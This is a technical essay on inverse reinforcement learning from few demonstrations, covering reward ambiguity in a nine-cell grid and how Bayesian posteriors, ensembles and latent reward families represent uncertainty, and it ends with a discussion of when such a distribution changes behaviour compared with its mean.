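# Learning a distribution over reward functions from few demonstrations, and using it to explore

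## Why a few demonstrations leave the reward function undecided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward by assigning a number to each state of the environment, or to each pair of state and action. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must then add terms for the gaps in front and behind, and balance them all by trial and error.

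Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone doing the task. The difficulty is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. This has been known since the first IRL algorithms, and Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An IRL method can pick one reward function from that set by some rule, or it can keep many of them as a distribution and let the agent's behaviour depend on how much they differ.

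### A grid with nine cells

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way. A small grid is enough to illustrate what follows.

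| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | ends the episode |
| **2** | | | |
| **1** | start | | ends the episode |

The agent starts in A1 and moves up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place. Entering C1 or C3 ends the episode. Suppose entering C1 gives a reward of 10, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving right twice then gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

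The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman optimality equation, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write in this form (with s′ and a′ for the next state and action):

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

In B1, moving right has a Q-value of 10. Moving down hits the wall and wastes one step, so its Q-value is 9. Moving up or left has a Q-value of 8.1. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so in B1 it moves right.

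A demonstrator walks from A1 through B1 to C1, and a learner receives the recording and the map but not the reward. The recording contains two decisions and leaves out six of the nine cells.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning is the simplest use of such a recording. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the demonstrated actions as the correct outputs. On the grid, it learns to move right in A1 and B1. The training data doesn't include C2, so the action there depends on how the fitted policy extrapolates. A network trained only on the target "right" will probably move right in C2 too, and keep running into the wall forever.

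An agent can reach such places through its own mistakes. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) lists the usual causes, including scarce demonstrations, imperfect optimisation and states that the agent can only partly observe. One mistake takes the policy outside the demonstrated states, where it is more likely to make another. If an early error can cause errors at every later step, the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives as the worst case for discrete problems. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, the growth can be exponential. Cloning still often works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes tasks that policies trained on human demonstrations solved but competing reinforcement-learning methods did not. It attributes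 many failures to demonstrations that poorly cover the states the policy encounters in use.

IRL can supply an action for C2, because a reward function gives every cell a number and planning with those numbers yields an action in every cell. If the learner recovered the true reward, an agent blown into C2 by the wind would step down into C1. Arora and Doshi add that a reward function usually still works after small changes to the environment that would make a copied policy useless. Both advantages depend on the numbers in the unvisited cells being right, and the recording may not determine those numbers.

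### Ambiguity that unlimited data cannot remove

Imagine that the learner watches the demonstrator for ever. Some rewards would still be impossible to tell apart.

In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every behaviour is optimal, including moving right twice. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies all Q-values by the same constant, so their order doesn't change. Adding a constant to the reward for every step also preserves the order in a task that never ends, but not on this grid. With a bonus of 2 per move, wandering indefinitely would be worth 20, while stepping from B1 into C1 would be worth 12.

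Potential shaping is the subtler case. Choose any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 where the episode ends, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 5 in B1 and zero elsewhere. Stepping from A1 into B1 now gives a reward of 4.5, and stepping from B1 into C1 gives 5, so the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. The shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change, even though someone reading the new reward would conclude that the demonstrator valued B1 for its own sake.

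How much ambiguity remains depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact set of indistinguishable rewards for several assumptions. If the demonstrator is optimal and takes each of the tied best actions some of the time, an endless recording in which it never moves up from B1 shows that moving up is worse. That rules out the all-zero reward, but not rescaled or shaped versions of the true reward.

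A fallible demonstrator reveals more about the reward function than a perfect one. Suppose the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ*), where the rationality coefficient κ sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. With κ = 1, the demonstrator moves right from B1 about 60% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to about 85%, so a learner who knows κ can infer the scale of the reward from the frequency of mistakes. The learner still can't detect shaping, because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only other remaining ambiguity is how reward is divided among the states an action can lead to, provided the action's average reward stays the same.

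The remaining candidate reward functions all lead to the same optimal actions in the original environment, so the ambiguity does no harm to an agent that will act optimally there. It can matter when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that if a learned reward depends on the state an action leads to, it can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. More data of the same kind doesn't help with this, but more varied data does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for demonstrators with a particular kind of randomness in their choices, watching them pursue the same goal under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

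### Ambiguity from having few demonstrations

A few demonstrations can also leave the reward for an unvisited state undecided. If entering C1 still gives a reward of 10, entering C3 could give some unknown reward x. From B1 the agent can reach C3 in three moves, for a discounted reward of 0.81x, so moving right remains optimal as long as 0.81x is at most 10. The same limit applies at A1. Every value of x up to about 12.3 therefore fits the recording perfectly, including large negative ones. C3 could be a state to avoid, or it could give a larger reward than C1 but be too far away to be worth reaching.

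Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that trajectories from an optimal demonstrator leave the reward in unvisited states almost free, provided it does not make leaving the demonstrated path worthwhile. In this example, that restriction is the ceiling of 12.3. The candidate reward functions all fit what the demonstrator did, but they differ on what to do in C2, where an agent should go up if x is above 10 and down if it is below.

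Without the map it has had so far, the learner can be sure of fewer rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers a learner that has only the demonstrator's trajectories and does not know where the other actions lead. On the grid, a learner with the map can accept a reward that gives 1 for moving up from A1 and nothing for moving right, because the detour loses 1.71 through delay. A learner without the map cannot be sure that this reward fits, since both moves might lead to the same place. It can be sure only of rewards under which the demonstrated action immediately gets at least as much as any alternative. Lazzati and colleagues call this a bitter lesson, since it brings IRL close to behavioural cloning and its limitations.

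*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations shrinks when a new demonstrator visits unseen states and actions, provided that this demonstrator is close enough to optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Their score measures how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the recovered reward, so zero is ideal. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the score from 0.389 to 0.043 for a method that keeps only rewards compatible with every demonstrator, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it received a bound on how suboptimal each demonstrator was, which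 may be unknown in practice. A reward that is the same everywhere remained compatible however many states and actions the demonstrators visited.

### Why one fitted reward has to guess

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) gives these two ambiguities as the reasons a single reward estimate can be a problem. An IRL method that returns one function must assign some reward to C3. A method that sets unseen cells to zero sends an agent in C2 down, while a neural network that happens to output 12 for C3 sends it up. The demonstration supports neither value over the other. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls such methods "best-case" because they work if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. The alternatives it describes consider the whole set of candidate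 rewards and choose the policy that does best either in the worst case or on average. Averaging requires a weight for each candidate, and Bayes' rule supplies these weights as a reward posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the data.

Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020) argue in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* that most IRL methods look only for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, and that demonstrations contain no information about how to outperform them. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* for cases where data are extremely scarce.

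The grid shows when this is right. If the reward in C3 were really 20 and the demonstrator never found out, walking there from A1 would return 14.6 instead of 9. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator rules this out, because 20 is above the ceiling, and under every reward function it accepts, no path from the start beats the demonstrated one. The argument is much weaker if the learner allows for mistakes. With κ = 1 and a reward of 20 in C3, the demonstrator would still move right from B1 about one time in 600, so the recording makes that reward improbable but doesn't exclude it. An agent could then in principle outperform the demonstrator, but it would need a reason to explore C3, and a single fitted reward function that assigns C3 a low value doesn't provide one.

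Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose that C3 gives a reward of +12 or −12 on a fresh coin toss at every visit, and the agent knows this. The randomness is in the world, so no number of visits will help the agent predict the next reward. Now suppose that C3 always gives the same reward, either +12 or −12, and the agent considers both equally likely. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it, and a single visit is enough if the agent can see the reward. The average reward is zero in both cases, so the agent cannot tell them apart from the average alone. Demonstrations can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. As Bajgar and colleagues note, the demonstrator in their model acts on expected rewards, so the demonstrations carry no information about how much rewards vary around their mean.

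Keeping many candidate reward functions is appealing because some of them place a reward in C3, so an agent that gives them weight has a reason to go there. Yu and colleagues' method, GIRIL, learns a family of reward functions from one short demonstration. They hold that the variety within this family helps the agent explore and is critical to beating the demonstrator. But in pure imitation learning the agent never observes the true reward, so visiting C3 may teach it nothing about whether the visit was worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues, who build on the same line of work, also warn that exploratory rewards of this kind may lead the agent to pursue an objective that the demonstrations never implied. The claim to be tested is that a distribution over reward functions, learned from a few demonstrations, helps an agent explore beyond what it was shown, and in a direction the demonstrator would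 have wanted.

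## Three kinds of distribution over reward functions and how each is learned

Researchers represent a distribution over reward functions in three ways. A reward posterior assigns a probability to every candidate reward. A reward ensemble is a small set of separately trained reward models. A latent reward family is a single model that outputs a different reward function for each value of a random input z. An agent can draw a reward from any of these and act on it, but what the spread of the draws means depends on the procedure that produced it. The posterior is the standard of comparison because its spread follows from stated assumptions about the demonstrator.

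### Bayes' rule for rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), starts from a prior p(R), the plausibility of each reward function before anyone has seen a demonstration. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the demonstrated actions if R were the demonstrator's reward. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which is the fallible demonstrator of the previous section with rationality coefficient κ. For demonstrations D, a list of states s and chosen actions a, the likelihood and the posterior are:

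p(D | R) = ∏ [ exp(κQ*(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(κQ*(s, a′)) ]

p(R | D) = p(D | R) · p(R) / p(D)

The Q-values are those of the reward R. The term p(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a demonstrator with κ = 2 chooses between two actions in one state, and only two reward functions are possible. Under R1 the actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, and under R2 they have Q-values of 0 and 0.5. A demonstrator with reward R1 picks the first action with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, while one with reward R2 picks it with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. If both rewards start out equally likely, one observed choice of the first action raises the probability of R1 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), about 0.77. Three such choices raise it to about 0.97. If the demonstrator then picked the second action once, the probability of R1 would fall only to about 0.85,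 because the model assumes that a demonstrator sometimes picks the worse action.

A third reward, R3, might differ from R1 elsewhere but give the same Q-values in this state. With equal priors, three choices of the first action give R1 and R3 probabilities of about 0.49 each and R2 a probability of 0.01. A thousand more choices would practically eliminate R2 but leave R1 and R3 equally probable, because every observation multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

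The nine-cell grid contains a range of such rewards. Entering C1 gives 10 and entering C3 gives an unknown x. When x is at most 10, heading for C3 is never better than heading for C1 from any cell the demonstrator could have stepped into, so x does not affect the Q-values in A1 and B1. The likelihood is the same for x = −12, 0 and 10, and the posterior keeps the shape of the prior over that range. When x is above 10, the walk to C1 is evidence against it. With κ = 1, one recording makes x = 12 a little over half as likely as x = 0, relative to the prior, and x = 20 about 450 times less likely. The recording separates x = 0 from x = 20 even though they give the same reward for every move the demonstrator made. To be inseparable, two candidates must also have the same Q-values in the visited states.

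With few demonstrations, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero, when most states probably have negligible rewards. For tasks with a few goal states, they propose a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. On the grid, a uniform prior would leave a reward of 9 in C3 as plausible as a reward of 0, while a Laplace prior would favour 0. They also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which returns a single reward function, picks the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. A method that returns a single reward function may therefore also rely on an unstated prior.

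### Sampling from the posterior

Evaluating the formula for each candidate reward requires its Q-values, and finding them means solving the whole planning problem for that reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

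1. Pick a random reward vector, with one number per state, and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new vector. If some other action is now better in any state, update the policy by planning again, starting from the old policy.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the new vector by that of the old one. Move to the new vector with that probability, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one. Otherwise stay.
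5. Return to step 2.

The vectors along the walk are the sample. The unknown p(D) cancels in step 4. The planning in step 3 is usually brief because a small change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, but a long walk may repeat this planning thousands of times.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N, if the prior is uniform and no reward exceeds a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Rescaling a reward to meet this limit changes the likelihood, although they consider the limit harmless because the optimal policy stays the same. With κ fixed and rewards that small, the Boltzmann model describes a demonstrator who acts almost at random, so the demonstrator's choices contain little information.

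Their posterior is also flawed because it replaces the Boltzmann model's sums over actions, which depend on the reward, with one constant. This leaves only exp(κQ*) for the chosen actions, which favours any reward that gives every action a high value. A reward with Q-values of 5 for both actions in the example above would score e¹⁰, about 22,000, against e², about 7, for R1, although a demonstrator with the first reward would have no preference between the actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this choice of formula "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their version keeps the sums and treats κ as unknown, with its own prior. That prior matters because κ and Q* enter the model only as a product, so demonstrations alone can't distinguish a careful demonstrator with small rewards from a careless one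 with large rewards.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their sampler on random decision problems and mazes, with 100 runs each. An agent that planned with the inferred reward did better than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The simulated demonstrators made random mistakes, and an agent that plans with a good estimate of the reward can avoid those mistakes without discovering anything the demonstrators didn't know.

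Going from Q-values to rewards is far easier than going from rewards to Q-values. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

On the original grid, moving right from A1 has a Q-value of 9, and the highest Q-value in B1 is 10. One subtraction gives the reward for the move, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that uses this shortcut. ValueWalk proposes a full set of Q-values and computes the rewards from them. It then evaluates the prior at those rewards and the likelihood at those Q-values, corrects for the change of variables, and accepts or rejects the proposal. The calculation is also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to propose candidates that are far away but still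 probable, whereas PolicyWalk takes small random steps.

On a grid with 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.20. With 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds, a version of PolicyWalk with slope-based proposals took 18, and ValueWalk took 0.77. The better proposals therefore made sampling about 13 times faster, and the move to Q-values made it a further 24 times faster. On the 9-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

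That grid had a goal cell that gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and a dangerous cell that gave −30. After 50 demonstrated steps, the posterior still included mildly negative rewards for the goal, since the demonstrator might have gone there to end the episode and escape negative rewards elsewhere. In the samples, the goal had a negative reward only when other cells did too. A separate range for each cell would ignore this dependence and allow combinations that the demonstrations make very unlikely.

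Another way to avoid planning is to use data from other tasks. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes a collection of training tasks with both demonstrations and known reward functions. It estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward by measuring how often similar actions occurred in similar states under similar rewards. Mandyam and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards equivalent to the true one. As the case of R1 and R3 would suggest, it doesn't narrow down to the true reward alone.

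### Fitting an approximate posterior

ValueWalk also handles tasks with continuous states, but it took between 2 and 19 hours on three simple control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Variational inference is faster. It starts with a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) uses this approach in a method called AVRIL, which took one to five minutes on the same tasks.

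In AVRIL, one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. Fitting these properly would require the Q-values for every reward drawn from the distribution, and training a deep Q-network for just one reward can take hours. AVRIL instead trains a single Q-network alongside the reward network, with an objective that has three parts:

- The Q-values should make the demonstrated actions probable.
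- The reward distribution should stay close to the prior.
- The reward implied by the Q-network, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), should be probable under the reward distribution. A weight λ sets how strongly this counts.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this joint training "theoretically suspect" because a Q-function corresponds to one reward function and can't represent a distribution of them. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) raises the related problem that the reward keeps changing while the Q-network trains, whereas reinforcement learning normally holds it fixed.

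AVRIL's posterior can show where the reward is most uncertain but understate how uncertain it is. In Chan and van der Schaar's gridworld, the standard deviation of the reward was high where the demonstrator rarely went and low elsewhere. But on the small grid with the goal and the dangerous cell, the posterior was so narrow that the true rewards of both cells were extremely unlikely under it. Bajgar and colleagues explain that this happens because AVRIL uses a single Q-function. Once the Q-values are fixed, the inverse Bellman equation allows only one reward, and some spread remains only because AVRIL enforces the equation loosely. If λ is too low, the posterior falls back to the prior, and if it is too high, the posterior collapses towards a point.

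QVIRL, the 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that determines how strongly its Q-value is correlated with the others. These define a joint normal distribution over all Q-values, which the inverse Bellman equation turns into a distribution over rewards. That equation includes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of two normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the replacement has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. With more than two actions, QVIRL repeats this approximation, one pairwise maximum at a time. Training makes the demonstrated actions more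 probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change what the demonstrator does. Suppose that two Q-values have means of 1 and 0, each has a standard deviation of 1, and κ is 2. If they always rise and fall together, their difference is certain, and the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.88. If they vary independently, QVIRL's formula gives about 0.75. A method that ignored the correlations would count uncertainty about the overall level of the Q-values as uncertainty about the choice.

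Bajgar and colleagues tested the calibration of QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with normally distributed rewards. The simulated demonstrator had κ = 2 and gave five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. For comparison, they drew 5,000 samples from the exact posterior with ValueWalk.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
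| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward nearly half the time, even though the researchers had chosen λ to bring AVRIL as close as possible to ValueWalk on ten separate grids.

Good coverage alone does not show that a method has learned anything. If the true rewards come from the prior, the prior's 90% intervals contain them 90% of the time without any demonstrations. The small distance between QVIRL's posterior and ValueWalk's is therefore better evidence for QVIRL than its coverage. The test also favoured all three methods because the demonstrator followed the Boltzmann model. People may not follow it, and if the likelihood is wrong, even an exact posterior can concentrate on the wrong rewards.

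QVIRL also works in larger environments. It learned two Atari games from 20 demonstrations and raw screen images, but there was no exact posterior for these games to check its uncertainty against. In continuous environments, the training objective shapes the uncertainty only at states in the training data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the demonstrator never visited, for example from the agent's own attempts at the task. If the training data contain only demonstrations, the uncertainty in unvisited states depends on how the network extrapolates, and an exploring agent would need the uncertainty estimates most in those states.

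### Ensembles and where their disagreement comes from

The ensemble approach trains the same kind of reward model several times and treats disagreement between the models as uncertainty, instead of using Bayes' rule. The training runs must differ in some way, and what the disagreement means depends on how they differ.

The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to give each network its own random seed, which sets its initial weights. The members then agree where they have enough data to fit and extrapolate differently elsewhere. The size of their disagreement depends on the architecture and the initial weights, neither of which was chosen to express a belief about rewards. Seed ensembles also respond to evidence differently from a posterior. In the two-action example, three identical choices were stronger evidence than one (0.97 against 0.77). But a network that minimises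 its average error has the same minimum whether each data point appears once or three times, so the spread of a seed ensemble need not shrink when the data is repeated. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a result of this kind for dropout, a related technique that randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce variation.

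A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on its own resampled data. Given ten demonstrations, each member gets ten drawn with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. The members therefore train on noticeably different data, and their spread shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. With a single demonstration, however, every member gets the same recording. Resampling the individual steps is possible, but on the grid this only changes the weight on each of the two moves, and no resampled set contains information about C3.

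In the extreme case described by Osband and colleagues, an agent has only ever observed rewards of zero, and all members of a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) gives the same explanation for why the members' estimates tend to align in unvisited states when rewards are rare. Both works are about estimating Q-values from observed rewards, but the argument also applies to reward models, since resampling cannot add information that the data lack.

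Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each member a fixed random prior network. The recipe for each member has four steps:

1. Initialise a trainable network f at random.
2. Resample the data, or add noise to them.
3. Create a second network p with random weights that never change.
4. Train f so that the sum f + p fits the data.

Training makes f compensate for the prior network p where there are data, so the members agree there. Elsewhere, f is not trained to cancel p, so the members disagree because their prior networks differ.

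In a simple case this recipe gives exact draws from the posterior. Suppose the only unknown is the reward x of one state, the prior for x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone has measured x as y, with noise of variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Each ensemble member is the x with the smallest total squared distance from two numbers, a draw from the prior and y plus fresh noise of variance 1. That x is the average of the two numbers, so across members it has mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which matches the posterior. Without a measurement, each member would keep its draw from the prior. A bootstrap ensemble would have only one measurement to resample, so every member would return y.

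Osband and colleagues prove that the match is exact for linear models with normal noise, but acknowledge that it no longer holds for neural networks. IRL is even further from the exact case because demonstrations are choices, not noisy measurements of the reward.

A small ensemble also misses unlikely possibilities. After three choices of the first action, R2 still had a probability of almost 3%. Five draws from that posterior would all be R1 about 87% of the time, so the ensemble would show complete agreement. This matters if the agent's plan would be disastrous under R2.

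Ensembles of rewards learned by IRL have an additional problem with scale. One member might assign a reward of 10 for entering C1 and another 20, with everything else at zero. Both rewards make the same actions optimal, so the disagreement has nothing to do with the goal. Potential shaping can have the same effect. Using the disagreement therefore requires first putting the rewards on a common scale, or comparing the policies they lead to.

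Vashishtha proposes putting the prior on the data as an alternative to training many networks. The method mixes the real data with invented data points from a prior distribution, gives every point a random weight, and trains one network on the mixture. Repeating this with new invented points and weights produces another draw. With n real data points and a prior of strength α, the real data carry n/(α + n) of the weight on average, so the invented points matter less as real data accumulate. Unlike resampling, the method can add data for states the agent has never visited. Vashishtha developed it for Q-values. Using it for IRL would require deciding what an invented demonstration should look like, which would amount to choosing a prior over the demonstrator's goals.

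### What z must encode in a latent reward family

A latent reward family r(s, a, z) needs only one network. Fixing z gives a complete reward function, so the family can contain infinitely many reward functions, while an ensemble has five or ten. Changing z can also change the rewards of many states together, so the family can represent connections like the one on the 9-state grid, where the goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were too.

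Feeding a random input z into a network represents uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted only if z changes which behaviour is best and stays fixed while the agent pursues that behaviour. If z just multiplies the whole reward by a random positive factor, the rewards vary widely but all lead to the same policy. If z does set the reward in C3 but the agent draws a new z at every step, C3 behaves like the coin toss in the previous section, and an agent that plans ahead can only act on the average reward.

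Each value of z also needs the right probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations under r(s, a, z). Ordinary training instead makes the demonstrations as probable as possible on average over z. In the two-action example, a family that outputs R1 for every z gives a single choice of the first action a probability of 0.88, while a family that outputs R1 for half the values of z and R2 for the other half gives it an average probability of 0.57. Training therefore favours the family with no spread, although R2 should still have a probability of 23%. A prior over the reward functions themselves, like the one in QVIRL, counteracts this collapse, but a prior over z alone does not, because the network can ignore z.

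Demonstrations from many different tasks can also keep the family of rewards diverse, since no single reward explains them all. Meta-IRL methods learn a reward that depends on a context variable for the task, which serves as z. Mandyam and colleagues note that these methods produce a point estimate of the reward, not a posterior. The variation across contexts reflects how much the training tasks differed. It represents uncertainty about a new demonstrator's goal only once someone infers from the new demonstration which context values are still plausible. GIRIL, the method of Yu and colleagues, also generates rewards from a random input, so whether their variation represents uncertainty about the goal depends on what that input encodes after training.

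### Spread that means something else

Several other methods produce a set or a distribution that resembles uncertainty about the reward function. The most similar is the feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues define theirs by linear constraints, which admit a reward if every demonstrator's return under that reward is within a stated distance of the best possible. The set doesn't assign probabilities to its members. In the two-action example, if the demonstrator is assumed to be perfect, one choice of the first action excludes R2, and a later choice of the second action excludes R1 as well, leaving neither in the set. If the demonstrator may lose up to 0.5, both rewards remain after the first choice and the set doesn't rank them, whereas the posterior makes R1 more than three times as probable as R2. Treating all members as equally probable isn't always possible. On the grid, the feasible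 values for C3 run from about 12.3 down without limit, and no uniform distribution exists over an infinite range.

The reward itself can also be random. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a robot handling fragile objects, where the same action in the same state can turn out better or worse depending on how contact occurs. Wu and colleagues contrast their approach with Bayesian IRL, in which the reward function is deterministic but unknown. Because the Boltzmann model depends only on average rewards, they use a stronger condition called first-order stochastic dominance, which says that for every threshold, the demonstrator's return should be at least as likely as the learner's to exceed it. They train the reward distribution as an approximate Bayesian posterior but also draw a new reward from it at every step, so its width alone doesn't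 show how much of the spread more data would remove.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns that an agent might receive, where ordinary methods estimate the average. It does not infer a reward function. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference between this distribution and uncertainty with a coin. After 50 heads and 50 tails, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior believes that the probability of heads is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and more tosses will narrow this belief. A distributional method learns that heads and tails each come up half the time. That distribution stays just as wide after a million tosses, so an agent can't use its width to decide what is worth exploring.

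Maximum-entropy IRL, which dates from 2008, learns a single reward function, although its definition includes a probability distribution over trajectories. The method assumes that, in a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. If the only two trajectories have returns of 1 and 0, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time. This distribution describes how behaviour varies under one reward function. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues therefore count maximum entropy among the criteria for choosing a single reward. They also note that its formula can replace the Boltzmann model as the likelihood in Bayesian IRL, where the distribution over rewards comes from the prior and Bayes' rule. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the guarantees of maximum-entropy IRL on its own keep the learned policy close to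 the demonstrator's, so the policy is almost certain to perform neither much worse nor much better.

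## When a distribution over rewards leads to different behaviour than its average

An agent can have a perfectly calibrated distribution over reward functions and still behave exactly as if it had only their average. Suppose a demonstrator always takes action A, which gives a reward of 1. The agent believes that another action, B, gives the same reward in every episode, which is 3 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7. The expected reward of B is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so an agent that acts only once should take A, just as it would if it were certain that B gave 0.2.

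### Why the average is often enough

The argument extends to tasks with many steps. A policy determines how often the agent can expect to take action a in state s. Call this number d(s, a), with later visits discounted by γ. The expected return of the policy under a reward function R is the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. Averaging over the distribution of reward functions gives:

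E[ Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a) ] = Σ d(s, a) · E[ R(s, a) ]

The right-hand side is the return of the same policy under the mean reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under the whole distribution as under its mean, so the same policy is best for both.

Ramachandran and Amir use this argument to show that an agent can plan once, with the posterior mean, and still minimise its expected policy loss, which is the gap between the best possible return and its own. They state the result for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but their proof works only when the losses are added. Lazzati and Metelli extend the argument to an agent that acts in a new environment and must keep a known cost within a budget. So a distribution is not useful merely because its candidate rewards lead to different behaviour in the new environment. In C2 on the nine-cell grid,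 an agent whose mean estimate for C3 is 4 should go down to C1, however widely its estimates vary.

The argument has three premises:

- The agent cares only about expected return, and not about how much the return might vary.
- The visits d(s, a) don't depend on which reward function is true. This holds if the agent never observes anything that carries information about the reward.
- The score of a policy is the total reward from one run, and not, for example, the best of several runs.

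The agent may also be uncertain about how the environment works, as long as what it learns about the environment gives it no information about the reward. This condition fails, for example, when a demonstrator has avoided a corridor and the agent doesn't know whether the floor is slippery or the demonstrator dislikes the place. If the agent finds the floor dry, dislike becomes the more likely explanation, so the agent has learned something about the reward.

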